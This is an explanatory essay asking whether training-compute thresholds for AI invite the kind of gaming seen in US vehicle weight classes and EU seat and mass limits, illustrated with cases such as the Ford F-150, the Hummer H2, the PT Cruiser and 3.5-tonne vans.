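# Do training-compute thresholds for AI invite the gaming seen in vehicle weight and seat limits?

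## What is a regulatory threshold, and what counts as gaming one?

A regulatory threshold is a number in a rule at which duties, taxes or exemptions change. For example, the United States sorts trucks into classes by gross vehicle weight rating (GVWR), the maximum loaded weight that the manufacturer declares. In the European Union, a passenger car may carry at most nine people, including the driver. Since 2023, rules for artificial intelligence have also set thresholds, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, and a US executive order that the government later rescinded set one at 10^26.

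Some manufacturers have designed vehicles to fall on the side of such a threshold where compliance costs less, and AI developers might do the same. "Gaming" is a loose word for this that covers several kinds of behaviour, some of them unlawful. A product can also fall below a threshold by accident.

### Why rules draw lines

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which officials compare a quantity with a set value and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Its examples from outside AI show two purposes. A US business with less than $500,000 in annual revenue can be exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties, which spares small firms work they would struggle to manage. A US bank with $250 billion or more in assets gets extra attention from the Federal Reserve, so supervisors can concentrate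 on the few banks whose failure would do the most damage. In both cases a firm can check its own figure and know in advance which side of the threshold it falls on.

The alternative to a threshold is to judge each case on its merits, which is expensive. *Buenas Notches*, Slemrod's (2013) review of tax thresholds, mentions the test US tax officials use to decide whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. It has twenty factors, many of them difficult or impossible to measure. A single number avoids that kind of argument, but most harms grow gradually, so a threshold separates cases that are nearly alike. A bank with $249 billion in assets, for example, is not meaningfully safer than one with $251 billion.

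The number is also usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what lawmakers care about. From 1696, England taxed houses by the number of windows they had. *The Window Tax* (Oates and Schwab, 2015) calls this a kind of predecessor of the modern property tax. Anyone can count windows from the street, but valuing a house takes more work. Owners responded by boarding up windows, and builders put up houses with very few of them. A householder who boarded up a window was no poorer than before. Every proxy has this weakness, because people can change the thing measured without changing the thing it stands for. Vehicle rules use weight as a proxy for how people will use a truck, and AI rules use computation as a proxy for risk.

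### Notches and bunching

How much people stand to gain from gaming a threshold depends on what changes when they cross it. Economists call a threshold a notch if a tiny change in a product or income there makes the total burden jump. Shaviro (2010), a tax-law professor, gives the deliberately silly example of a 10% income tax that applies only to people who earn $100,000 or more, but applies to all of their income. Someone whose income rises from $99,999.99 to $100,000 would owe $10,000 in tax because of one extra cent.

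A person who earns exactly $100,000 keeps $90,000, and would need to earn about $111,000 before tax to take home $100,000. Nobody who can choose freely should want an income between $100,000 and $111,000, so people pile up just below $100,000 and leave a gap just above it. This pattern is called bunching. A kink is milder than a notch. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the research method, defines a kink as a change in the slope of the options open to people and a notch as a change in their level. Ordinary income-tax brackets are kinks, since the higher rate applies only to income above the line.

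Real notches can be nearly as abrupt as Shaviro's. In one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, the yearly property tax was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones. The higher rate covered the whole flat, so crossing the line cost 1,682.40 shekels a year, by Slemrod's calculation. In practice, the range just above a notch is rarely empty, because some people do not notice the line and others cannot adjust. Slemrod cites research on Pakistan's income tax in which many wage earners had incomes in this range, although no one should choose it.

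### Four ways to land on the cheaper side, and one coincidence

Threshold gaming means changing a product, its classification or its reported figures mainly to put the product on the favourable side of a threshold. Whether a change counts as gaming depends on its main purpose, and it also matters which of the three was changed.

The simplest response to a threshold is to actually change the product, even if only slightly. The United States once taxed arrow shafts that measured 18 inches or more, and Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017), in *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation*, report that manufacturers made arrows 17.9 inches long.

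In reclassification, a thing stays much the same but moves into another legal category. For example, a company might turn an employee into an independent contractor who does the same work at the same desk. Redesign and reclassification can overlap. According to Gillitzer and colleagues, when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck soon came on the market with glass windows in place of the panels and upholstered seats in the back. The redesign made the vehicle more like a car but kept it in the same tax category as other panel trucks.

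Splitting means dividing one thing into several, each below the threshold. Slemrod relays an anecdote about people in Jerusalem who buy two adjacent flats, each under 120 square metres, and knock down the wall between them. At 2010 tax rates, two 100-square-metre flats would together owe 8,136 shekels a year, while a single 200-square-metre flat would owe 10,940.

Finally, there is false reporting, where only the figure on the form changes. The tax tables in US income-tax returns assign one amount of tax to each narrow band of income, so tax rises slightly at the edge of each band. Slemrod found taxpayers bunching within these bands and interpreted this as a sign of evasion. That is plausible because it is easier to misstate a deduction by a few dollars than to control real earnings that precisely.

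Redesign is lawful because a 17.9-inch arrow is in fact under 18 inches. False reporting is unlawful, and in tax it separates evasion from avoidance. Whether the other two are lawful depends on the rule. A company may classify a worker as a contractor if the worker meets the test for that category, but it breaks the law if the label is a sham. Splitting is lawful where the rule treats each piece separately, though lawmakers can require officials to add the pieces together. Many tax systems also have anti-avoidance provisions for arrangements whose only purpose is to save tax. Regulators worry about lawful gaming because it can still defeat the purpose of a rule.

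Suppose a toymaker sells 12-inch arrows for toy bows. These also escape the tax on 18-inch shafts, but the toymaker may never have heard of it. This fifth case is not gaming, because the product lies below the line for unrelated reasons. Gillitzer and colleagues separate buyers in the same way in their model. Some would have chosen a product on the low-tax side anyway, some shift down to the line because of the tax, and some want the high-tax product enough to pay the tax.

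The first two groups can look identical from outside. Unusual bunching at the threshold shows that some products are there because of it, but not which ones. Judging a single product requires other evidence, such as an earlier design, a version sold where the rule does not apply, or internal documents.

Even a pile-up just inside the line can mislead, because sharper measurement can look like a change in behaviour. Xufeng He (2026) illustrates this in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, which simulates firms that learn by trial and error under vague rules and under precise, machine-readable ones. With precise rules, the share of firms whose conduct was actually just inside the line rose from 0.367 to 0.411. The share that appeared to be there in the regulator's measurements rose from 0.281 to 0.403, almost three times as large an increase. The firms are invented, so these numbers can't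 be applied to any actual industry.

### What training compute measures

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model processes data. Text data is split into tokens, fragments roughly the size of a short word. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions, on floating-point numbers, the usual format for storing numbers with a fractional part. Each of these arithmetic steps is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs performed during training.

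Training compute is a total number of operations, not a speed, though the two are often confused because their abbreviations are similar. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI, with a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

For most language models there is a handy rule of thumb:

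C = 6ND

C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting the work per parameter per token. The model needs about two operations (one multiplication, one addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

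A single A100 would need some 190,000 weeks to do that much computation at its rated speed, which real training runs do not reach. The total is above the EU's threshold and below the former American one. Under the formula, the developer could bring this model below 10^25 by cutting the data to about 4 trillion tokens, or by keeping the data and shrinking the model to about 110 billion parameters.

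Training begins with pre-training, usually the largest run, in which a model learns from a huge body of general data, typically by predicting the next token. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so the smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability with far less compute of its own.

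A regulator would choose training compute largely for the reasons that favour thresholds in general. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, and that the companies renting out the chips can check it without seeing the developer's data or code. Compute also tracks cost. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in computing and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts most small developers. They acknowledge that compute is a weak proxy for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. They therefore advise using compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues reached much the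 same view a year later.

### Goodhart's law and the worry about AI

The fear that developers would game compute thresholds goes back largely to *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker. Hooker argues that FLOP thresholds are so loosely specified that they invite manipulation, and invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular value of it. Later writers still draw on the essay. For instance, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites it in discussing how compute thresholds erode.

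Hooker's list of loopholes can be sorted by the kinds of response above. Distillation is redesign, since it produces a different model that took less training. So are techniques that spend extra compute when the model is answering questions, which a count of training operations leaves out. Reclassification was possible under the American order, which set a much lower line, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A developer could avoid that line by keeping such data under half of the total. Splitting is possible where a product consists of several models, each under the line, because the rules did not make clear whether to add up their training compute. Hooker also notes that the rules did not specify whether to count theoretical or measured operations, so a developer could report the more favorable figure without exactly lying.

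Developers could use these gaps to escape a rule, but Hooker does not document any who did. One of the examples, Galactica, had some ability in biology and would probably not have counted as a "biological" model under the order. But it dates from 2022, a year before the order existed, so, like the toy arrows, it is not a case of gaming.

Much of Hooker's other argument, that the link between compute and risk is shifting, also falls outside gaming. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. Such gains can make a threshold meaningless even if no one tries to evade it. Heim and Koessler, who replied to Hooker the same year, class them as natural progress, not circumvention.

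They also think compute is hard to game because, with the training method fixed, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model, and so probably a less risky one. This is a good answer to the worry that a developer could cut compute to a tenth and lose nothing, but a weaker one near the threshold. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations is almost as capable as one trained with 10^25, much as the 17.9-inch arrow was almost as good as the 18-inch one. The argument also assumes that the training method stays the same, and distillation changes it.

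Hooker's essay does not discuss vehicle weight or seat limits. Its only road examples are speed limits and blood-alcohol limits for drivers, which Hooker says work as hard thresholds because fixed lines suit stable, predictable quantities. But those limits govern what a driver does on a given day. A vehicle weight class is closer to a training-compute threshold, because a manufacturer sets a truck's weight rating when designing it, just as a developer chooses the model's size (N) and the amount of training data (D) before a training run.

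## How did US weight classes change the vehicles that manufacturers build?

US weight classes depend on a vehicle's gross vehicle weight rating (GVWR). *FMVSS Interpretation* (Dyson, 1976), a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), quotes the federal definition from 49 CFR 571.3: "the value specified by the manufacturer as the loaded weight of a single vehicle." Weighing a vehicle therefore cannot determine its GVWR.

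Dyson also quotes a minimum for the rating, which must at least equal the empty weight plus the rated cargo load plus 150 pounds for each seat. A pickup that weighs 4,000 pounds empty, with three seats and a rated cargo load of 1,500 pounds, needs a rating of at least 5,950 pounds. But the manufacturer also chooses the rated cargo load, so it can raise or lower this minimum. *FMVSR Interpretation* (Armstrong, 1972), an earlier NHTSA letter, explains that the minimum was there to prevent understated ratings. The minimum does not stop a manufacturer from choosing a high rating.

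### What changes at each weight

The Alternative Fuels Data Center's *Vehicle Weight Classes & Categories* (2025) divides US trucks into eight classes, from Class 1 (up to 6,000 pounds) to Class 8 (above 33,000). These classes affect manufacturers only because lawmakers and agencies have attached duties to some of the boundaries. They have also added a boundary at 8,500 pounds, which splits Class 2.

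| GVWR | What has changed at this weight |
|---|---|
| 6,000 lb | Federal emission standards for light trucks stopped here until 1978, and fuel-economy standards did in 1979. Above it, business vehicles escape a cap on tax write-offs. |
| 8,500 lb | The light-truck emission class has stopped here since 1979. Fuel-economy standards did from 1980, and large SUVs above the line stayed exempt until 2011. |
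| 10,000 lb | Federal safety rules for commercial vehicles in interstate trade start just above it. |
| 14,000 lb | The federal category of heavy-duty pickups and vans ends here, as does a special limit on tax write-offs for SUVs. |
| 26,000 lb | Drivers of heavier trucks need a commercial driver's licence. |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Heavy-duty pickup trucks and vans* sets a 14,000-pound limit. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) applies a 10,000-pound limit and adds together the weight ratings of a truck and its trailer, so an operator can't avoid the rules by splitting a load between two vehicles that are each under the limit.

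Vehicle manufacturers had an advantage above the 6,000- and 8,500-pound limits, although people usually picture gaming as staying just below a limit, as manufacturers did with 17.9-inch arrows. The emission and fuel-economy rules for light trucks stopped at those weights, and heavier vehicles faced looser rules or none. Regulators presumed that a heavy truck hauled cargo, while a light one might be a family's second car. A manufacturer could therefore build a heavier-duty truck to escape a rule meant to cut pollution or save fuel.

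### The Ford F-150 and the 6,000-pound line

For the 1975 model year, Ford added a pickup, the F-150, between its F-100 and its larger F-250. The F-100 was rated at 5,500 pounds and the F-150 at 6,050, Ford archivist Long reports in *The Understated Debut of an Icon* (2025). At the time, only trucks up to 6,000 pounds counted as light-duty trucks under the federal emission rules, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics.

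Those last 50 pounds mattered because of the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that breaks down pollutants. Ford began fitting converters that same year. California's approvals show how emissions equipment differed on either side of the weight line. The California Air Resources Board's *Executive Order A-10-38* approved a 300-cubic-inch engine for the F-100 with exhaust gas recirculation, air injection and a catalyst. *Executive Order A-10-45* approved an engine of the same size for Ford's heavy-duty vehicles, a class that began above 6,000 pounds, and listed only "engine modification".

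It is harder to establish that Ford built the F-150 for this reason. Long found that the minutes of planning meetings record Henry Ford II's approval of the idea on 21 November 1973 but reveal little about where it came from. Ford's confidential guides for its salesmen listed the truck's ability to run on leaded or unleaded fuel as a selling point. Lead ruins a catalyst, so this was a benefit of not having one. Ford evidently knew that customers would value the exemption, but that does not prove it chose 6,050 pounds to get it. The F-150 was also a stronger truck, with a maximum load rating only ten pounds below the F-250's.

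Chevrolet's version makes the regulatory explanation more likely. Chevy Hardcore's *Was the Chevy Big 10 Really Created to Cheat Emissions* describes how General Motors (GM) fitted two-wheel-drive C10 pickups with heavier suspension, brakes and tyres from the larger C20. This raised the rating to 6,050 pounds, the same as Ford's, so the truck needed no catalytic converter. GM offered the package only on two-wheel-drive trucks, which were the half-ton pickups that the stricter 1976 rules covered. Chevy Hardcore is an enthusiast website, so its account of GM's motive is weaker evidence than a company document. But two rivals are unlikely to have chosen the same figure, 50 pounds over the line, by chance.

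The best evidence from the time is *Resolution 76-16* (1976), in which the California Air Resources Board found that the weight ratings of many former light-duty trucks had risen in recent years, moving them into the heavy-duty class, with "no significant change in the basic use patterns" of these vehicles. That counts against the explanation that manufacturers were responding to customers who had started doing heavier work. The Board named no company and made no finding about motive, but it extended car-like testing to trucks rated up to 8,500 pounds. The federal light-truck class expanded to the same weight in 1979.

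The 6,000-pound line still exists in tax law. Section 280F of the US tax code caps how much depreciation a business can deduct each year on a passenger vehicle, but exempts trucks and SUVs rated above 6,000 pounds. This rule also favors heavier vehicles, but the saving goes to the buyer, so the manufacturer gains only if the tax break increases sales. Many large SUVs would exceed 6,000 pounds without any tax break, so a rating above the line is weak evidence of gaming. An existing model whose rating rose from 5,900 to 6,100 pounds with few other changes would be much more suspicious.

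### The Excursion, the Hummer H2 and fuel economy

The United States regulates fuel economy through Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards, which apply to a manufacturer's fleet average. NHTSA's *Reforming the Automobile Fuel Economy Standards Program* (2003) recounts that the first light-truck standards covered trucks with weight ratings up to 6,000 pounds, and that NHTSA raised the ceiling to 8,500 pounds the next year. Trucks above the ceiling did not count towards the average.

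Leaving out a few thirsty vehicles can make a large difference. Suppose a manufacturer sells 90 trucks that travel 21.5 miles per gallon (mpg) and 10 that travel 12. The fleet average is the total distance divided by the total fuel, if every truck drives equally far:

100 ÷ (90/21.5 + 10/12) ≈ 19.9 mpg

The manufacturer's average misses the 2004 light-truck standard of 20.7 mpg. If its ten least fuel-efficient trucks have weight ratings above 8,500 pounds, they are excluded from the calculation, the average rises to 21.5 mpg, and the manufacturer complies without saving any fuel.

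*Investigation of Class 2b Trucks* (Davis and Truett, 2002), a study for the US Department of Energy, lists a weight rating of 8,600 to 9,200 pounds for the Ford Excursion, one of the largest SUVs ever sold. Both the Excursion and GM's Hummer H2 were above the ceiling. Work Truck's *Rules Regulating Gas Mileage Face an Overhaul* (2003), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that NHTSA wanted to close the loophole that exempted the H2 from fuel economy limits.

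In Davis and Truett's list of models, the three-quarter-ton Chevrolet Suburban, the Chevrolet Express and GMC Savana 2500 vans, and the commercial version of Ford's E-250 van all had weight ratings of exactly 8,600 pounds, just above the 8,500-pound limit for the fuel-economy standards. This suggests that manufacturers may have chosen the ratings to escape the standards. Davis and Truett also found that features such as heavy-duty springs could determine which side of the limit a truck of this size fell on, so a manufacturer could take a truck out of the standards with fairly small changes. But Ford rated the recreational version of the E-250 below 8,000 pounds, which kept it inside the standards. A company set on escaping them would have had reason to raise that version's rating above the limit too.

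NHTSA's 2003 notice summarises the comments it received on raising the ceiling from 8,500 to 10,000 pounds. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said manufacturers had made several large SUVs just big enough to escape the rules. GM replied that its models above 8,500 pounds had lighter versions that could carry as many passengers. It argued that anyone who only wanted seats would choose the lighter version, which cost less to buy and run, so people who bought the heavier one must need its other features. This explains well why customers bought the heavier trucks, but not why so many of them were rated at 8,600 pounds rather than, say, 8,400.

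NHTSA wrote that the ceiling encouraged manufacturers to offer vehicles above it. When discussing possible weight-based standards, it expected "small, strategic adjustments" to vehicles near a boundary. It doubted that manufacturers would add large amounts of weight that customers didn't want, since a design stays in production for at least four to eight years and the rules may change in that time. A cluster of models 100 pounds over the ceiling is about what small adjustments would produce.

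Ford's intent with the Excursion is less clear. Its engines were the same sizes as those in Ford's F-250 Super Duty pickup, which was rated at 8,800 pounds. An SUV that shares so much with a work truck might well end up above 8,500 pounds even if Ford gave no thought to fuel economy. Ford and GM both gained from the exemption, but the main evidence that they deliberately avoided the rules with the Excursion and the H2 is the vehicles' weight ratings and the size of the benefit.

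The market figures don't suggest that manufacturers moved large numbers of vehicles above the 8,500-pound line. By NHTSA's count, SUVs made up about a tenth of the roughly 500,000 vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds. These heavy SUVs were less than 1% of all SUVs, and their sales had been stable for several years. Davis and Truett estimated that yearly sales of all vehicles in this weight range rose by 37% between 1989 and 1999, from 379,000 to 521,000, while sales between 6,001 and 8,500 pounds doubled. Their figures are least reliable near the boundary, because sales records did not separate the two groups and Davis and Truett had to assign half of the borderline models to each group. Even so, sales grew more slowly in the exempt range above 8,500 pounds than in the regulated range below it.

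SUVs and passenger vans up to 10,000 pounds lost the exemption in 2011, as *Which Vehicles Are Tested*, a US government web page, records.

### A car that counted as a truck

Features other than weight could also qualify a vehicle for a looser fuel-economy standard. In 2004 a manufacturer's passenger cars had to average 27.5 mpg, but its light trucks had to average only 20.7. A vehicle could meet NHTSA's definition of a light truck in several ways. One was to have enough ground clearance for off-road use and either four-wheel drive or a weight rating above 6,000 pounds. Another, the flat-floor provision, covered vehicles whose rear seats the owner could remove with simple tools to leave a level cargo floor.

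The Chrysler PT Cruiser, a small vehicle, qualified as a truck because of its floor. CBS News quoted the car-industry analyst John McElroy, who thought most people would see this as cheating: "It's never going to be used as a truck." Like Chile's panel trucks with windows, the PT Cruiser carried people but was legally classed as a goods vehicle.

As a truck, the PT Cruiser faced a lower fuel-economy standard. It also used less fuel than most trucks, so counting it as one raised the average fuel economy of Chrysler's trucks, as WardsAuto's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate* explains. That left room for Chrysler to sell trucks that used more fuel. The effect was large enough that when Chrysler announced a convertible version, a US official thought it could make compliance harder, according to Work Truck's *Chrysler to Build PT Cruiser Convertible in 2004*.

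There is good evidence that this rule influenced design. Before minivans existed, Chrysler asked NHTSA to revise the definition so that future compact passenger vans would count as trucks. NHTSA answered in 1980 by pointing to the flat-floor provision, and said in its 2003 notice that this answer helped create the minivan market. In the same notice, it described the vehicles of the day as "designed with the regulatory distinctions in mind". A vehicle's classification could depend on details of its seats. In 2000, NHTSA took the view that the provision did not cover seats that merely folded flat.

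Manufacturers disagreed, telling NHTSA that light trucks had multiplied only because customers wanted larger and more versatile vehicles. Customers did like minivans, and removable seats make room for large items. Because demand could also explain these designs, the evidence that the rule influenced them is stronger for Chrysler's vans, where the company asked about the rule in advance, than for any feature of the PT Cruiser.

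NHTSA has since narrowed its definition of a truck. Two-wheel-drive SUVs with a weight rating of 6,000 pounds or less have counted as cars since the 2011 model year, according to the Department of Energy. A rating above 6,000 pounds can still help a two-wheel-drive SUV qualify as a truck.

### Staying under 26,000 pounds

A driver generally needs a commercial licence for a truck rated above 26,000 pounds, so a business with lighter trucks can hire from a larger pool of people. AI laws with compute thresholds also make it an advantage to stay below the threshold, since their duties apply to models above it.

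Mack Trucks rates its MD6 at 25,995 pounds and advertises that the truck does not require a commercial licence. The next model up, the MD7, is rated at 33,000 pounds, exactly the top of Class 7. The evidence of intent is much better here than for the Excursion, because Mack uses the exemption as a selling point and it is hard to think of an engineering reason to stop five pounds short of 26,000.

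Some truck owners have said in writing that they wanted lower weight ratings to avoid a licence requirement. In October 1992 the owner of McKinney Vehicle Services, a rental company in California, wrote to NHTSA about its 50 or so trucks, each rated at about 28,000 pounds. Business had fallen sharply since California began requiring a commercial licence above 26,000 pounds. The owner asked how to lower the ratings to 26,000 pounds so that customers would no longer need the licence.

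GM fitted heavier parts to get the Big 10 over 6,000 pounds, so the buyer received a stronger truck. McKinney instead wanted to change the gross vehicle weight rating (GVWR) without changing the trucks. NHTSA referred the owner to a letter it had sent another rental firm the year before, in which it explained that only a manufacturer can assign a GVWR, so a change by anyone else would have no legal effect.

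Such requests are still common. NTEA, a trade association for companies that fit out work trucks, reports in *Rerating gross vehicle weight rating (GVWR)* (2018) that most of the questions it receives about re-rating come from customers who want to get down to 26,000 pounds and avoid the licence. Customers also seek ratings of 10,000 pounds. Raybuck (2022), in *Rerating a vehicle to 10,000 pounds GVWR and below*, describes a dealer who wanted to re-rate a new truck from 10,600 pounds to 10,000 because of the rules on driver qualifications.

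A manufacturer may lawfully give a truck a lower rating, as long as it respects the minimum. GVWR limits how heavily people may load the truck, so lowering it is different from misreporting a measurement. Cutting a rating from 28,000 to 26,000 pounds removes 2,000 pounds of permitted load. An owner who respects the new limit gives up that capacity in exchange for the exemption, but if the owner keeps loading the truck to 28,000 pounds, it exceeds its rating and only the paperwork has changed.

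Re-rating a new vehicle into a lower weight range can also bring additional safety requirements, according to Work Truck, and whoever makes the change is responsible for meeting them. Under guidance from FMCSA (1997), a rating below the line removes the need for a commercial licence only within limits on passengers and dangerous cargo. A vehicle built for 16 people, or one with enough hazardous material to need warning placards, requires a commercial licence at any weight.

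## What do the EU nine-person and 3.5-tonne limits do to vehicle design?

The European Union sets its passenger limit at nine people, lower than the American 16. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) puts a vehicle built mainly to carry people in category M1 if it has at most eight seats besides the driver's and no room for standing passengers. A vehicle with more seats is legally a bus, in category M2 if its maximum mass is 5 tonnes or less and M3 if it is heavier. M1 therefore includes ordinary cars and large passenger vans that hold no more than nine people.

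Category N1 covers goods vehicles with a maximum mass of up to 3.5 tonnes, or about 7,700 pounds, and heavier lorries fall into N2 and N3. Maximum mass is the European counterpart of GVWR. The nine-person and 3.5-tonne limits resemble the American 26,000-pound line because vehicles below them face less strict rules.

### What changes at the tenth person

Several EU laws use the nine-person limit, so one extra seat can bring a number of new duties at once.

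| | Up to nine people | Ten or more | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Category B, the ordinary car licence, generally up to 3.5 tonnes | Category D1 for up to 16 passengers, D for more | Directive 2006/126/EC |
| Driving time | Exempt from the EU rules | Limits on driving hours, compulsory breaks and a tachograph | Regulations 561/2006 and 165/2014 |
| Coach operators | No EU operator licence | Firms that carry passengers for payment must show good repute, sound finances and professional competence | Regulation 1071/2009 |
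| CO2 standards | The vehicle counts towards the manufacturer's average for cars | The car average leaves it out, and buses come under the heavy-duty rules | Regulations 2019/631 and 2019/1242 |

A tachograph is a device that records a vehicle's speed and its driver's hours. The European Union's driving-time regulation applies to passenger vehicles "constructed or permanently adapted for carrying more than nine persons including the driver". Because the limit depends on how the vehicle was built or adapted, the regulation covers a 12-seat minibus even when it carries only three passengers.

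Some ten-seaters escape part of the burden. Confartigianato's *National exceptions Regulation 561/2006* (2015) lists individual countries' exemptions from the driving-time rules, including one for parents of four or more children who drive a vehicle with 10 to 17 seats. For a taxi firm or a hotel, though, the tenth seat is a steep notch, in economists' terms, because the business must find drivers with a bus licence and, if it charges for the ride, also qualify as a coach operator.

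### Why so many vans have nine seats

Passenger vans such as the Renault Trafic and the Ford Tourneo Custom have up to nine seats, including the driver's, in three rows of three. Nine is the most an M1 vehicle may have, but it is unclear whether this design is gaming the limit.

The cluster of van models at nine seats is probably not, for the most part, a result of gaming. Seats come in whole numbers, a van of this size has room for about three rows of three, and buyers want something they can drive on an ordinary licence, so one would expect many nine-seat models without any trick by the manufacturer. The law may well be partly responsible, since some buyers would take a tenth seat if it brought no extra legal duties. But a nine-seat van carries fewer people than a ten-seat one, and much of the purpose of the bus rules is to address the number of people at risk, whereas the 17.9-inch arrow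 did everything an 18-inch arrow did.

The CO2 standards give another reason for doubt. A nine-seat diesel van emits more than a typical car, so selling it as an M1 vehicle tends to raise the average that regulators use to judge the manufacturer's cars. A tenth seat would take the van out of that average. A company interested only in its CO2 figures would have some reason to go over the limit, as Ford and GM did with their heaviest SUVs. Manufacturers offer nine seats anyway, which suggests that the licence matters more to their customers than the CO2 average matters to the manufacturers.

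A cluster just under a limit is stronger evidence of gaming when the limited quantity can be adjusted in small steps. Seats come in whole numbers, so going from ten to nine gives up a tenth of a van's capacity. A developer can cut a model's training compute by 1% or less, so a cluster of models just under 10^25 operations would be harder to explain innocently than a cluster of vans with nine seats.

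### Taking seats out

Under Annex I of the European Union's vehicle regulation, a removable seat counts if its anchors are in the floor, whether or not the seat is fitted. This makes it harder to build a van for ten or more people, take out enough seats to get it approved as a car, and put them back later. An owner who wants a lower count has to remove the anchors as well as the seats.

Under the annex, each bench space at least 400 mm wide counts as one seat, so a 1,600 mm bench counts as four. A van with that bench at the back, three seats in the front row and three in the middle would hold ten people. But a space doesn't count if something such as a fixed console box stops a person from sitting there naturally. A manufacturer could lawfully put a box in the middle of the bench, which would bring the count down to nine, and sell the van as a car. The manufacturer would be changing the design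 to meet the limit, although the change would also remove a usable seat. A wheelchair space counts as a seat too, so a van with eight passenger seats and one wheelchair space is a bus.

These provisions show that lawmakers expected people to take seats out, but they don't show how often owners do it or how often inspectors catch someone who has put a seat back in. The manufacturer is responsible for putting a vehicle in the right category, and a national authority approves it. After that, each country must test at least one vehicle a year for every 40,000 newly registered, with a minimum of five tests. A country that registers two million vehicles a year would have to test at least 50. Tests on that scale might find a manufacturer that misdescribes a whole model, but are unlikely to find an individual owner who refits a seat.

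Seats also decide whether a van counts as a goods vehicle. An N1 van may have at most six passenger seats, so a nine-seat version of the same body has to be an M1 car. Vans with more than two passenger seats must also satisfy a formula:

P − (M + 68N) ≥ 68N

P is the maximum mass in kilograms, M the mass of the vehicle ready to drive, and N the number of passenger seats, with 68 kg allowed for each passenger. With all passengers aboard, the van must still be able to carry at least their weight in goods. Suppose a van has a maximum mass of 3,000 kg and weighs 2,200 kg ready to drive. With five passengers, it has 460 kg left for goods and needs 340 kg, so it passes. With six, it has 392 kg left and needs 408 kg, so it counts as a car.

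The six-passenger version would pass if the manufacturer could justify a maximum mass 16 kg higher. The formula thus leaves some room for small adjustments, but it does test whether the vehicle can carry goods. The American flat-floor provision, which let the PT Cruiser count as a truck, depended on whether the owner could remove the rear seats. By contrast, if the last row comes out easily in a van with the driver and load in a single body, the EU rule requires the cargo area to be long enough with all the seats in place.

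### Vans rated at 3.5 tonnes

Driving a goods vehicle above 3.5 tonnes generally requires a lorry licence, apart from a newer exception for some vehicles up to 4.25 tonnes. The driving-time rules traditionally started at 3.5 tonnes too, but since July 2026 the European Union has applied them to international goods transport above 2.5 tonnes. Both driving-time limits include the mass of any trailer, so an operator can't stay under them by moving part of the load from the van into a trailer.

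When the Commission was about to review these laws in 2017, Irish Environment listed other rules that applied to lorries but not to vans. Lorries had speed limiters set at 90 km/h, paid road tolls under the EU's framework, and faced restrictions on carrying goods within a foreign country. In Germany, *Maßnahmen zur Erhöhung der Verkehrssicherheit von Kleintransportern* (Roth, 2012), a study of van safety for the federal road research institute, found that van drivers generally had no qualification beyond a car licence. Only half of those interviewed had attended any training in the previous five years.

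A manufacturer can serve this market by declaring a maximum mass of 3,500 kg for a van whose structure could bear more. Iveco sells its Daily van in versions from 3.5 tonnes to about 7 tonnes, which shows that one basic design can sit on either side of the limit. It doesn't prove that Iveco understates the lightest version, because the heavier ones have stronger parts. Declaring a low figure is lawful, as it is with a GVWR, and reduces the load the buyer is permitted to carry.

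How much a buyer gives up by choosing the 3.5-tonne version of a van depends on the cargo. A parcel van usually runs out of space before it reaches its weight limit, so a courier may lose nothing. But a van that weighs 2,200 kg with its driver can legally carry only 1,300 kg, and a load of milk can reach that weight with much of the cargo space still empty. The firm can then make a second trip, buy a lorry, or overload the van.

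It is less clear how many operators have moved from lorries to vans because of the limit. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, says that vans have increased in countries that charge lorry tolls from 3.5 tonnes. It cites a Belgian transport workers' union, which reported a marked increase in vans a year after Belgium introduced such a toll in 2016. But home delivery was also growing and would have put more vans on the road without a toll, so neither observation shows how much of the increase the toll caused. By Roth's figures, German registrations of vans up to 3.5 tonnes rose only 23% in twelve years, from about 1.43 million in 1996 to 1.76 million in 2008. MORA, the mobility council of Flanders, likewise concluded that the number of light goods vehicles there had grown less explosively than people often assume, and called for more data. In 2017, the European Commission's own review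 board told the Commission that it had not sufficiently shown how van operations were developing.

### Overloading

Loading a 3.5-tonne van to 5 tonnes is closer to false reporting than to redesign, although the van's plate is correct and only the load is unlawful.

The best-known figures on overloaded vans come from Britain, which had the same 3.5-tonne limit as an EU member and kept it after leaving. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which carries out roadside checks, weighed 2,381 vans in 2015 and found 88.5% of them overloaded, according to Honest John's *Vast majority of vans are ‘dangerously overloaded’* (2016). In 2014 the share was 84% of 3,337 vans. DVSA (2014) wrote that it found vans overloaded 90% of the time.

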